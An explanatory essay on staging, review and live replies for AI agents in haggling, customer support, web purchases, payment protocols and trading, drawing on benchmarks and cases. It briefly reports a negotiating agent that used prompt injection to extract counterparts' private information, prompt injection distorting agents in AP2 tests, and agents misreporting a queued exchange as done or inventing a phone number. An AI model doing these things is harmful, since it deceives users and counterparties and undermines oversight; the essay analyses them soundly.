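If buyers never wait, 40% of them pay $60 and another 20% pay $40, so Celine earns $32 on average. But a buyer who expects the second price will always wait for it. Then 60% of buyers pay $40 and nobody pays $60, so her average falls to $24, less than with the firm price.

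She could discourage waiting by offering the second price only half the time and otherwise ending the conversation. A buyer who would pay up to v dollars gains v − 60 by accepting at once and an average of (v − 40)/2 by waiting, so accepting is better only if v is above 80. One buyer in five pays $60. The two in five who would pay at most between $40 and $80 wait, and they get the bike for $40 half the time. Her average revenue falls to $20.

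| Celine's policy | Average revenue if buyers never wait | Average revenue if buyers wait when it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Firm price of $50 | $25 | $25 |
| $60, then always $40 | $32 | $24 |
| $60, then $40 half the time | $28 | $20 |

The general proof reduces every possible haggling procedure to one function, H(v), the chance that a buyer who would pay up to v ends up buying. If F(v) is the share of buyers who would pay less than v and f(v) is the corresponding density, the seller's expected revenue from one buyer is

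∫ H(v) J(v) f(v) dv, where J(v) = v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

The term subtracted in J(v) reflects the revenue the seller loses by making it easier for low-value buyers to get the item, because every higher-value buyer then has more reason to imitate them. In Celine's case J(v) = 2v − 100, which is negative below $50 and positive above it. Revenue is highest when H is 0 wherever J is negative and 1 wherever J is positive, which is a firm price of $50. If J changes sign several times, a single price is still best, because H cannot fall as v rises.

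When more buyers are waiting, the seller should hold out for a higher price. In the same example, if there are many buyers and bringing in each new one costs $1, the best price is close to $90.

A firm price is easy to stage. The owner approves one message and the condition for a sale, and the agent has nothing more to decide whether the buyer says yes or no. Staging might even make the price more believable, since the agent can't send a lower offer without another review. This works only if the buyer knows about the review and doubts that the owner would approve a discount.

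Riley and Zeckhauser's result depends on the assumption that the seller can bind herself to a strategy and that buyers know it. They suggest that large stores with reputations can do this, but the owner of an antique shop on a back road cannot, because a passing motorist has no reason to think the first price is final. Celine's agent was closer to the antique dealer, since it had no reputation to protect and had already said it was open to discussion.

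The buyers must also be risk-neutral, caring only about their average gain. If they dislike risk, the seller can do better by inviting bids and being more likely to accept higher ones, because cautious buyers will bid close to their limit. Buyers must also reason about what waiting will bring. Otherwise, the middle column of the table applies and haggling does better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a paper on bargaining in supply chains, notes that existing tests do not establish whether AI agents bargain coherently by the standards of economic theory.

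The theorem also assumes that the seller cannot go back to an earlier buyer. Riley and Zeckhauser give an example with two buyers, each of whom would pay at most $50, $75 or $100, with chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 (their prices multiplied by 100). If the seller cannot go back, the best plan is to ask the first buyer for $75 and the second for $50, which earns $68.75 on average. A seller who can go back can earn about $73.44 on average by asking the first buyer for $87.50, then the second for $75, then the first again for $50. The seller moves to the next price only after a refusal, but sets all three prices before meeting anyone, so a reviewer could approve the plan in advance.

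Even a seller who never haggles has to learn from live replies if she does not know the market. In another of their examples, either every buyer would pay $50 or most would pay $100. The seller first asks for just under $50. A refusal rules out the first possibility, so she asks the next buyer for nearly $100. She cannot choose the second price well until the first buyer has answered.

### A competition with more than 100,000 negotiations

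Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested how bargaining styles fare against many opponents. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Every agent faced every other agent in three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports more than 180,000 for the later published version.

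The researchers used another model to score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Agents with warmer prompts reached deals more often in all types of scenario, and they earned more points overall in the rental and job scenarios. Among completed deals, however, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones, and dominant agents claimed more points.

A firm price involves the same tradeoff, since Celine's $50 price fails half the time by design. It can still be the best choice when price is the only issue. The rental and job scenarios had several issues, and both sides could gain by giving way on the points that mattered less to them. Riley and Zeckhauser's theorem does not cover such deals. Live replies are probably more useful in these deals, because an agent must learn what the other side cares about before it can propose a good exchange.

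These are correlations, and people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. Each participant approved a prompt before the final negotiations but had no control over the messages that followed. One of the agents most successful at claiming value exploited this with prompt injection, writing text that another agent would follow as if it were an instruction. Walsh reports that it tried to make its counterparts reveal their private information. If an agent reveals its limit this way, the other side knows it for the rest of the negotiation, and the owner cannot undo that by reviewing the deal at the end.

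## Customer support: conversations with a live customer

A shop's agent handling an exchange depends on the customer's live replies, because only the customer knows what is wrong, which replacement would be acceptable and whether to go ahead. This is true even though the customer and the agent usually want the same result and so have little reason to bluff.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer support agents. A language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. The agent gets a written company policy and tools for the company's database. The retail version has 15 tools, seven of which change records, and the agent may take at most 30 actions per conversation. The policy requires the agent to describe each change to the customer and get an explicit yes before making it. Afterwards, a program compares the database with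 the one outcome that the script and the policy allow, and checks whether the agent's messages contained any figures the customer needed.

### One exchange request, step by step

In one published transcript, an agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, serves a simulated customer named Yusuf Rossi. He wants to exchange two items from a delivered order, a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The agent takes 14 steps.

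| Step | What the agent did | Kind of step | Customer's reply it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asked for his email address | Message | His opening request |
| 2 | Searched for his account | Lookup | His name and ZIP code, which he gave instead |
| 3 | Asked which items he wanted to exchange | Message | None |
| 4 | Fetched the order | Lookup | His description of the keyboard he wanted |
| 5 | Fetched the shop's range of keyboards | Lookup | The same description |
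| 6 | Offered two keyboards, neither an exact match | Message | The same description |
| 7 | Set out the exchange and asked for a yes | Message | His choice between the two |
| 8 | Exchanged the keyboard | Record change | His yes |
| 9 | Reported success and a refund of $3.17 | Message | None |
| 10 | Fetched the range of thermostats | Lookup | His request to exchange the thermostat too |
| 11 | Offered the only match | Message | The same request |
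| 12 | Set out the exchange and asked for a yes | Message | His interest in that model |
| 13 | Tried to exchange the thermostat, and failed | Record change | His second yes |
| 14 | Transferred him to a human colleague | Handover | None |

The agent can run the four lookups immediately. The information it reads needs a check only when the agent puts it into a message, in case it sends one customer's details to another.

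The messages, by contrast, had to be sent live. Yusuf answered all seven, and the agent used each answer in its next step. If the runtime had held the first message, the conversation would have ended there, because the agent must identify a customer before it discusses an order and cannot do that with a placeholder reply.

A longer opening message could have collected some of the answers sooner, but customers do not always know what to mention. In an airline transcript, Mia Li asks for a flight from New York to Seattle. She says she doesn't want to leave before 11 a.m. only after the agent offers departures at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m. The offer prompted her to state this preference, though the agent probably didn't intend that.

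Customers sometimes tell the agent in advance what to do if their first choice isn't possible. Mia asked to pay with two travel certificates and said that if the airline accepted only one, the agent should use the $250 certificate and charge the rest to a particular card. The agent then didn't have to ask a follow-up question, but it had more instructions to get wrong. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) counts such fallback instructions among the features that make a support request difficult.

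### Holding the change to the record

The thermostat exchange failed because the shop allows only one exchange per order. The agent should have collected both items and submitted them together. Instead, it submitted the keyboard exchange first, which changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". The tool then refused the thermostat exchange because the order was no longer marked as delivered.

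Staging could have prevented this. If the runtime had held the keyboard exchange until the end of the conversation, a reviewer would have seen two exchanges for one order and could have combined them, for a total refund of $16.63. The delay would not have hurt Yusuf, because the shop sends a replacement only after processing the return.

While a change is queued, the agent may tell Yusuf that it has already gone through. In step 9, it reported that the exchange had been "successfully processed". That would be false while the exchange was still queued, and would remain false if the reviewer rejected it. If both exchanges had been queued separately, the agent could easily have told Yusuf that both had succeeded. The second would then have failed on commit, and he would have been waiting for a thermostat that would not be sent.

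A shadow copy of the order would help. The tools in τ-bench are short programs that check the order's status, the stock and the payment method, and they always give the same result for the same data. So a trial run on a copy would have produced the refusal while Yusuf was still there, and the agent could have discarded the first exchange and submitted both together. But a copy would not reflect what other customers buy later. One of the connections the agent offered Mia had a single economy seat left, which might have been gone by the time a reviewer approved the booking.

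A trial run also can't predict the reviewer's decision, so the agent has to choose words that will be true either way. It could tell Yusuf that it has submitted his request and that he will get an email with the decision by the evening. The shop's statuses, "exchange requested" and "return requested", are worded the same way. That answer is reasonable for someone swapping a keyboard, but not for a passenger who needs a seat on the next flight.

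Even without staging, an agent can misreport what has happened. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to build a complete support agent, and in some tasks they planted faults in the company's software. One fault causes a change to time out after it has taken effect, so the agent sees a failure even though the change succeeded. Another makes an operation look complete while it is still running. The best system's agents passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents designed by experts, although the tasks had many difficulties besides these faults.

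### What a reviewer could catch

The customer's yes is already a form of approval, but customers overlook things. In another transcript, a simulated customer wants to exchange a desk lamp for a dimmer one. The agent offers a medium-brightness lamp and a low-brightness one. She picks the medium one, which is as bright as the lamp she has, and confirms the exchange. A reviewer who compared her request with the queued change would have had a good chance of noticing that the new lamp was no dimmer.

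A change to the wrong person's account is harder to spot. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) added a second customer to the τ-bench data, whom the agent could not see with the standard lookup tool. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, two of the newest models, both changed the wrong account. A reviewer who saw only what the agent had seen would probably have approved the change, so a useful review needs its own search of the customer database.

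Yao and colleagues point out that an agent in τ-bench can make the correct return without asking for the customer's approval and still get full marks.

### When the customer has to act

Exchanges can usually wait for a reviewer, but a change that the customer must test during the conversation cannot. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom version in which the customer has to operate their own phone. The simulated customer has 15 tools that change the phone, such as one that toggles airplane mode, and 15 that read its state, such as one that checks the status bar. The agent can change the company's records, but it learns about the phone only from the customer.

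Suppose a customer abroad has no mobile data. The agent enables roaming on the account and asks them to try again. If the data still doesn't work, the agent moves on to another cause. But if the runtime has held the roaming change instead of applying it, the customer will truthfully report that the phone still has no data, and the agent will wrongly conclude that roaming wasn't the problem. This is worse than a placeholder reply, because the agent has no reason to doubt a real customer's answer.

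The runtime has no control over the phone either. When the agent tells a customer to reset a setting and the customer does it, the change never passes through a queue, so the last chance to review it is before the agent sends the instruction.

Barres and colleagues let the agent operate the phone itself in some runs to measure how much of the difficulty comes from working through another person. When the agent had to guide a customer, the success rate fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini, both OpenAI models from 2025. In other runs, they gave the agent a list of every action needed to solve the problem, and the success rate rose. A real support agent would not have that list, because the right actions depend on what is wrong with the phone.

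### Scores in 2026

Agents have improved greatly since these tests appeared. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Japanese version and also reports results for recent models on the English one. The first two rows below show earlier results, and the others are from 2026.

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 61.2% | 35.2% | – |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 74% | 56% | 34% |
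| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 87.3% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 80.7% | 87.3% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.9% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Japanese version) | 84.5% | 90.7% | 99.4% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the tasks and the simulated customers have changed over the years. The 2026 figures also count trials in which a model kept returning empty or malformed output as failures. The original scoring left those trials out, which inflated weak models' scores. The correction cut the airline score of one very small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 93.3% to 28.7%, but made little difference to the scores of strong models.

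Some of the remaining failures come from flaws in the benchmark. Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid, for example because the script did not specify which payment card the customer wanted to use, so the agent had to guess. On the 41 English airline tasks that needed no repair, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1%.

Anyone deciding whether an agent can change records without review should also ask how consistent it is. For this, Yao and colleagues defined pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

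pass^k = (c choose k) / (n choose k)

An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials has a pass^1 of 75%, but its pass^2, the chance that two trials both succeed, is 15/28, or 54%. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

Every message in these tests reached the customer immediately, so the scores don't measure how long a person would wait for a message that was held back.

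### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An agent that stages only its changes to records can still do damage through the messages it sends. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed retail conversations from 2024 and found that 55% of the failures involved wrong details in a tool call or wrong information for the customer. For instance, a simulated customer might cancel or exchange an item because the agent gave a wrong price. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also lists incorrect information among the realistic failures that τ-bench reveals.

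*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a real customer who acted on a chatbot's false statement. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Moffatt bought a ticket that day and a return ticket five days later, both at full price.

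In fact, Air Canada did not give the discount after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct rule. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, and so had to prove that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it negligently gave false or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the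 site against another.

The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the two flights would have cost with the discount. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Business Law Today cautions that the ruling is not a court decision. The case also isn't evidence about language models in particular, since Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked.

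The chatbot's message caused the harm, and the airline could not undo it by correcting the rule three months later, after Moffatt had bought the tickets and flown. A runtime that staged only record changes would have had nothing to hold, because the chatbot had not issued a refund or altered a booking.

A company could have a program check any statement about refunds or fees against its approved policy before the message goes out. This might take a second or two, short enough for a live chat. The program would catch a wrong deadline more reliably than it would catch a vaguely worded promise, and it would be only as accurate as the policy text.

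### Live chat and email

A human reviewer needs longer than a second or two, so the customer's patience matters. If a reviewer took two minutes over each of the seven messages to Yusuf, the live chat would last 14 minutes longer. Many customers would give up, even if every answer was correct. Yao and colleagues left some planning methods out of their tests because the methods might be too slow to help a user in real time, and a human reviewer would usually be slower still.

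Waiting does not affect the simulated customers in τ-bench. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* describes a variant, τ-Trait, that tests agents on impatient customers. *τ-Voice* (2026) covers spoken conversations, where even a few seconds of silence are awkward.

A customer would not notice the same two-minute delay in an email exchange. Moffatt wrote to Air Canada on 5 February 2023 and received a reply on 8 February. An agent could draft such a reply in seconds, and an employee could check it at any time in those three days. Each email would still need its own review, but the company could hold each one without ending the conversation.

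Seven rounds of email would be tedious, so the agent should ask for more at a time. It could handle Yusuf's request in three emails:

1. The agent asks for his name and ZIP code, both items, the replacements he wants and his second choices.
2. After looking up the stock, it sets out one exchange for both items, with the refund of $16.63, and asks for a yes.
3. Once he agrees, it queues the exchange along with an email confirming it. The runtime sends the email only after a reviewer has approved the exchange and the shop's system has accepted it.

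The third email avoids the problem in step 9 of the chat. Yusuf is not waiting at a screen, so the agent does not have to tell him anything about the exchange until it has happened.

Slow replies are risky because the facts can change during the wait. The keyboard may sell out between the second email and Yusuf's yes, so the runtime should repeat the lookup just before it commits the exchange. The customer's rights can also expire. Under τ-bench's airline policy, a passenger can cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, but some tickets become much harder to cancel after that. If a passenger asked to cancel in the first hour and the agent acted three days later, it would miss that window. Moffatt asked about bereavement fares on 11 November and flew the next day, so a carefully reviewed email three days later would have arrived after the flight.

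## Web bookings and purchases

A booking website is often easier for an agent to deal with than a customer in a chat, because it responds within seconds, its terms are rarely negotiable, and it often allows cancellation. The agent can get the live replies it needs by making reservations first, then cancel them if a reviewer objects. For many other purchases, the pages before the final click provide those replies, so the runtime has to hold only that click for review.

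### A holiday booking in Atomix

Atomix, the runtime by Mohammadi and colleagues, makes reservations early. In their example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email.

1. The agent requests all three reservations. The runtime makes them at once and returns the real confirmations.
2. The agent writes the confirmation email. The runtime holds it and returns a placeholder reply.
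3. Once every call has returned, the runtime seals the transaction, which means that the agent can add nothing more to it.
4. If the transaction passes the final checks, it commits. The runtime sends the email and treats the reservations as final.
5. If something has gone wrong, such as a failed flight booking, the transaction aborts. The runtime discards the email and cancels the reservations, starting with any that depend on others.

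The placeholder does no harm because the email is the last step. The agent learns from the real confirmations whether a seat and a room are available.

A short piece of code called an adapter sits in front of each tool and assigns every call to an effect class, which determines when the runtime makes the call.

| Effect class | Example | While the agent works | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A refundable flight hold | Runs at once and returns a real reply | The runtime cancels it |
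| Reversible with cost | A hotel room with a cancellation fee | Runs at once and returns a real reply | The runtime cancels it and the owner pays the fee |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | Waits, with a placeholder reply | The runtime discards it |
| Irreversible | An email or a bank transfer | Waits, with a placeholder reply | The runtime discards it |

Sealing gives the runtime a complete list of what the transaction has read and what it may change. The runtime can then check whether other agents are still working on the same things. It numbers all work in order. For a transaction T, e(T) is the highest number among its reads and effects, and R(T) is the set of resources they involve. For each resource r, frontier(r) records how far earlier work on r has finished. The transaction may commit only when

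frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

For example, one agent may be moving a hotel booking to new dates while a second agent, with a later number, is about to email the old dates to the traveller. The email waits until the first agent has finished. The runtime then detects that the second agent read the old dates, so it aborts that agent's transaction and has it try again.

Atomix tests whether a trip makes sense only through an optional check just before commit, which a developer could assign to a program or a human reviewer. When Mohammadi and colleagues tried 22 invalid transactions, Atomix committed all of them without the check and none with it.

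### What early reservations cost

A reviewer at that point sees a trip that is already booked, with real prices and reference numbers, and only the email is still unsent. If the reviewer rejects the trip, the owner pays to cancel it. If the hotel charges £30 to cancel and the reviewer rejects one trip in five, the average cost is £6 per trip. That may be a reasonable price for knowing that the room is available, but rejecting a trip with a non-refundable flight wastes the whole fare.

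*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent booking a trip on a €1,500 budget. To save time, the agent books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Each is within the budget, but together they cost €1,600. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a flight it can't return. It could have avoided the loss by reading both prices first, or by reserving the hotel and then checking the total before buying the flight.

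Early reservations also have effects that cancelling may not undo. Atomix can keep its other agents from relying on a reservation that may not last, but it can't hide the reservation from the hotel. Trofimov and Novikov call it "phantom compensation" when an outsider's reaction persists after the cancellation, for example when a supplier acts on an offer that the buyer later withdraws. Similarly, a small hotel might turn away another guest and end up with an empty room. Trofimov and Novikov accept that an agent sometimes has to take this risk when it negotiates.

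### Tests of Atomix

The main test used the retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. In the harshest setting, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as losing the reply to a change that had taken effect. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) cleanly, leaving no duplicate or half-cancelled actions. Six of the seven alternatives completed between 0% and 7%. The seventh, which restores the agent's saved state and repeats its calls, completed 16 tasks, so this test doesn't show that Atomix is better than it. Without injected faults, Atomix completed 6 of 10 tasks, which suggests that the faults had little effect on its completion rate, though ten tasks are too few to be sure.

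Mohammadi and colleagues had an agent prepare an email in a task that then failed for one of five reasons, including a timeout and a veto just before commit, with 100 trials for each reason. Atomix sent none of the 500 unwanted emails, the method that repeats calls sent 200, and an unprotected agent sent all 500. Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix was not simply blocking all email. Two older techniques also sent no unwanted emails, but they needed about 50 and 30 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

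The protection depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately gave the email the wrong effect class, 300 of 500 unwanted emails went out. In a separate test of labelling mistakes, a wrong class allowed 17 irreversible effects in 200 trials.

Developers will often have to write these labels themselves. Trofimov and Novikov surveyed 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Many carry the standard's labels, but these are coarse hints that can't fully express any of the properties a runtime needs to rule out failures like the stranded flight. One label doesn't always fit a booking tool, because the same tool may sell both refundable and non-refundable tickets. An Atomix adapter can choose the class from the details of each call, which works if they include the fare type.

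The experiments measured recovery from faults and unwanted emails, but not cancellation fees or how often a reviewer would reject a trip the agent had already booked.

### Two tickets that nobody can return

Holding irreversible actions until the end works less well when there are two of them. If an agent is booking a trip to a concert and neither the flight nor the concert ticket is refundable, Atomix holds both purchases, then releases them one at a time in the order the agent queued them. If the flight goes through but the concert has sold out, Atomix retries a few times, stops, and reports a partial commit, leaving the traveller with a nonrefundable flight and no concert ticket.

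Mohammadi and colleagues explain that no runtime can prevent this from the outside. The airline and the ticket seller would both have to let a buyer prepare a purchase and confirm it later, and ordinary web services and email servers don't offer that.

The order of the purchases still matters. If the concert has a 10% chance of being sold out and the flight has a 1% chance, buying the flight first leaves the traveller with an unwanted flight in 0.99 × 0.10 = 9.9% of cases. Buying the concert ticket first leaves them with an unwanted ticket in only 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9% of cases, because the runtime can stop before buying anything if the concert has sold out. The flight purchase then depends on the reply to the concert purchase, but the rule is simple enough to approve in advance. To look for another concert after the first refusal, the agent needs a new transaction, because it can't add anything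 to a sealed one.

### Purchases that commit at the last click

An agent buying shoes online usually doesn't need to reserve them early. It can search, choose a size, fill the basket and enter an address, and the shop responds to each step without selling anything. The sale happens when the agent submits the last form, after it has made every decision. A reviewer can therefore check the exact shoes, the total and the address before the agent submits that form, and this only delays the purchase.

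*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stops agents at the same point to test them safely on live websites. It has 153 everyday tasks on 144 sites, including purchases, reservations and job applications. For each task, a person first did the work by hand and identified the web request that would make it final. When an agent sends that request, a browser extension records its contents and blocks it, but all earlier requests reach the real site. A language model then judges whether the agent did the task correctly by comparing its run with the person's.

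The team also checked whether the agents had sent anything irreversible before the final request. The runs included 177,687 other requests of the kinds that can change data on a site, and 98.6% of these were for tracking, advertising, security checks and data queries. Only 464 contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment". The team inspected these and found they were draft checkouts, payment forms loading and price previews.

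I think this is good evidence that a single request often makes the whole commitment, but it doesn't show that this is always so, because Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks whose effects they could not contain by blocking a single request. Also, only about 18% of the runs succeeded, so much of the traffic came from agents that never finished the task.

The best of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. This result seems to have depended heavily on the harness, the program that lets the model control the browser. The project's software page, NAIL Group's *ClawBench*, lists 56.9% for the same model with a different harness, and 61.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a paper on how well shops' websites serve agents, points out that failures on live sites include both things the agent could not do and things the site did not allow. Of 26 failed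 Sonnet runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, eight had run into defences against automated visitors.

Another seven stopped shortly before the final submission. The benchmark counts that as a failure, but a final review requires the agent to stop there and show its owner the finished order.

A second version, described on TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* page, has 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms and scores the final request in two stages. A program checks that the agent sent the right kind of request to the right address, and a model then judges the contents. By mid-2026 the highest-ranked model was Claude Opus 4.7, with these results:

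| Standard | Share of tasks | Tasks out of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| The right kind of final request | 54.6% | 71 |
| Contents also acceptable, with unclear details accepted | 44.6% | 58 |
| Contents also acceptable, with unclear details rejected | 24.6% | 32 |

A reviewer asked to approve the last click would have received 71 requests, at least 13 of them wrong. Some errors are easy to miss. In one run of the first version, an agent invented a phone number for a form on a charity's website, and the judge still passed the run. The reviewer needs to see every field, because a summary of the order would probably leave out the phone number.

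### When the agent needs a reply to the last click

Some websites check a form only when the buyer submits it. The site might then reject a phone number for lacking a country code, an error the agent could fix immediately. If the runtime holds the submission for review, the error appears only after the reviewer approves the order. In one ClawBench run, Sonnet 4.6 filled a food delivery cart and declared the items correct, but its request lacked the cart's ID and could not have placed an order.

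A reviewer can approve the items, the total and the address, and let the agent correct the format and try again. Before the agent retries, the runtime must confirm that the earlier attempt failed. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that pays an invoice, receives no acknowledgment, and pays it again. An idempotency key prevents the second payment if the seller supports it. Otherwise, the agent should look for the order in the account before resubmitting.

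Holds on seats and rooms can expire during a review. If an airline holds a seat for 30 minutes and the agent takes 12 minutes to arrange the hotel and car, the reviewer has 18 minutes left. The shopping session can also expire. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) notes that changing a delivery address may depend on a cart that exists only in the current browser session. If that session ends before the reviewer approves the order, the agent has to rebuild it and check that nothing has changed.

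Prices can change in the same interval. The runtime can read the total again just before it submits the order and compare it with a limit the reviewer set. If she approved a £240 fare and allowed up to £250, the agent can buy at £248 but has to ask her again at £255. Without that margin, a fare that changes every few minutes could make the agent ask for approval repeatedly.

In an auction, a bidder learns whether a bid is enough only by placing it. Many auction sites make this easier with automatic bidding, where the buyer enters a maximum and the site raises the bid in small steps when someone else bids. If the owner approves a maximum of £60 for a used camera, the agent has nothing more to decide in that auction, as long as the runtime releases the bid before the auction closes. Two auctions for similar cameras are harder, because an agent that bids in both at once may win both. It should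 wait for the first result and bid in the second auction only if it loses the first. The owner can approve that rule beforehand, but the runtime can't apply it if it releases both bids together.

The buyer's bank can also interrupt a card purchase by asking the cardholder to enter a code or approve the payment in an app. The bank can send this request only after the agent submits the payment, so the agent can't deal with it during the review, and it usually expires within minutes. If a reviewer approves an order at noon and the runtime submits it at three, the payment may fail because the cardholder is in a meeting. It is safer to submit the order as soon as the cardholder approves it, while they are still at the screen. The bank's request gives the cardholder another chance to check the purchase, but it typically shows only the shop and the amount, so it would not reveal a flight on the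 wrong day.

ClawBench largely avoids tasks that depend on a live reply, because its designers removed those that require a government ID or a code sent by phone. Even so, some of the tasks that no model solved ended at a step that required a one-time code, email verification or billing details.

### Approving a cart or approving limits

New payment protocols for shopping agents set a fixed point in the purchase for the user's approval. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) describes the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, which lets an agent create, retrieve, update, complete or cancel a checkout session. A runtime could let the agent create and update the session live, using the shop's real responses, and hold only the command that completes the purchase until the user approves it.

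Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has separate modes for purchases made with and without the user present. Both rely on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorized.

According to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), when the user is present, the agent gets the shop's catalogue, creates a checkout and selects a payment method before the user approves the final checkout and the payment. The provider of the user's payment credentials then gives the agent a restricted payment token, which the agent sends to the shop with the signed checkout mandate. The shop checks that the mandate matches the checkout it signed earlier. AP2 links the payment mandate to the checkout with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the checkout's contents, so the code no longer matches if someone changes the cart after the approval.

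The other mode is for instructions such as "buy these tickets when they go on sale", an example from an earlier version of AP2. Here the user signs before there is a cart. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) sets out the order of events:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates, which contain limits in place of a finished order, and the user approves them. Each mandate includes the agent's public key, which ties it to that agent.
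2. The user leaves.
3. The agent puts together a cart, and the shop signs the checkout.
4. The agent finds open mandates whose limits cover this checkout. It then creates "closed" mandates for the exact purchase and signs them with its own key.

These open mandates are limits that the user approves before the agent starts acting live. They can specify which shops and items are allowed, according to the payments firm Eco. A user might allow two tickets at no more than £80 each from one named seller. The agent can then respond to what is on sale, for instance by buying £65 seats if the £80 ones have sold out. These limits prevent it from buying a third ticket, but they don't prevent it from buying two seats with an obstructed view unless the user excluded them.

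*a2a-ap2 0.3.1*, a software library for the earlier version of AP2, has a setting that determines whether the agent must still ask for approval once all the conditions are met. A user could leave that requirement on for holiday bookings and turn it off for tickets that sell out in minutes.

The signatures prove what the user authorized, but a user can authorize a bad purchase. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* notes that neither protocol specifies what information a person needs to approve a purchase. It also cites security tests of AP2 in which prompt injection distorted the agent's reasoning before anyone signed, so the mandate was valid but did not match what the user wanted. A user who is present can still notice the wrong item in the final cart, but one who signed limits the day before cannot. AP2's *Flow Examples* also does not specify how the agent should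 choose between the mandates it holds.

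## Trading: orders that reveal the market

An order can be worth placing even if it loses money, because other traders' responses to it can show how the price is likely to move next. In *Exploratory Trading*, Clark-Joseph (2012) found a group of very fast traders who seem to place small orders for this reason, and estimated what those orders cost and earned.

### Small orders that lose money

The study covers trading from 17 September to 1 November 2010 in the E-mini S&P 500 future, a contract that tracks an index of large US companies. An average day's trading was about two million contracts, worth $115 billion. Clark-Joseph had a regulator's records, which labelled every message with its account and timed it to the millisecond. The public record doesn't show who placed each order.

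He picked out 30 high-frequency traders, accounts that trade very large volumes but end each day with little change in what they hold. He then looked at their aggressive orders, which trade immediately against the order book, the market's list of waiting offers to buy and sell. The gap between the best buying and selling prices was almost always $12.50 per contract. An aggressive order costs half of that plus fees, so the price had to move about $6.40 in the trader's favour for the order to break even. Eight of the 30 accounts did better than break even on average and also outperformed ordinary traders active at the same time.

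All eight lost money on their smallest orders.

| Size of aggressive order | Share of the eight traders' aggressive orders | Share of their aggressive volume | Favourable price move per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 contracts or fewer | 61% | 5% | $4.08 to $4.20 |
| More than 20 contracts | 39% | 95% | $7.75 to $7.90 |

Each trader lost about $7,150 a day on the small orders, roughly 7% of an average day's profit. More than half of these orders moved the account further from a zero position, and the smallest of those lost money too, so not all of the losses came from getting rid of unwanted contracts.

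Clark-Joseph explains the small orders as probes. In this market, about 75% of aggressive orders go the same way as the one before, so it is easy to predict whether the next will be a purchase or a sale. It is much harder to predict whether a run of purchases will move the price. The price stays where it is if sellers quickly replace the offers that buyers take, and rises if they withdraw their other offers. The order book shows how many offers are waiting but not what the sellers will do next, which a trader can find out by buying a few contracts and watching.

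His model puts a value on this. Let u be the chance that sellers are withdrawing, v the chance that a predictable run of orders is coming, N the largest follow-up order the trader can place, and α the cost of trading one contract. Costs and gains are in ticks, the smallest price step, worth $12.50 per contract. If the price moves one tick when a run of orders meets withdrawing sellers, a one-contract probe has an expected net gain of

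N × v × u × (1 − α) − α

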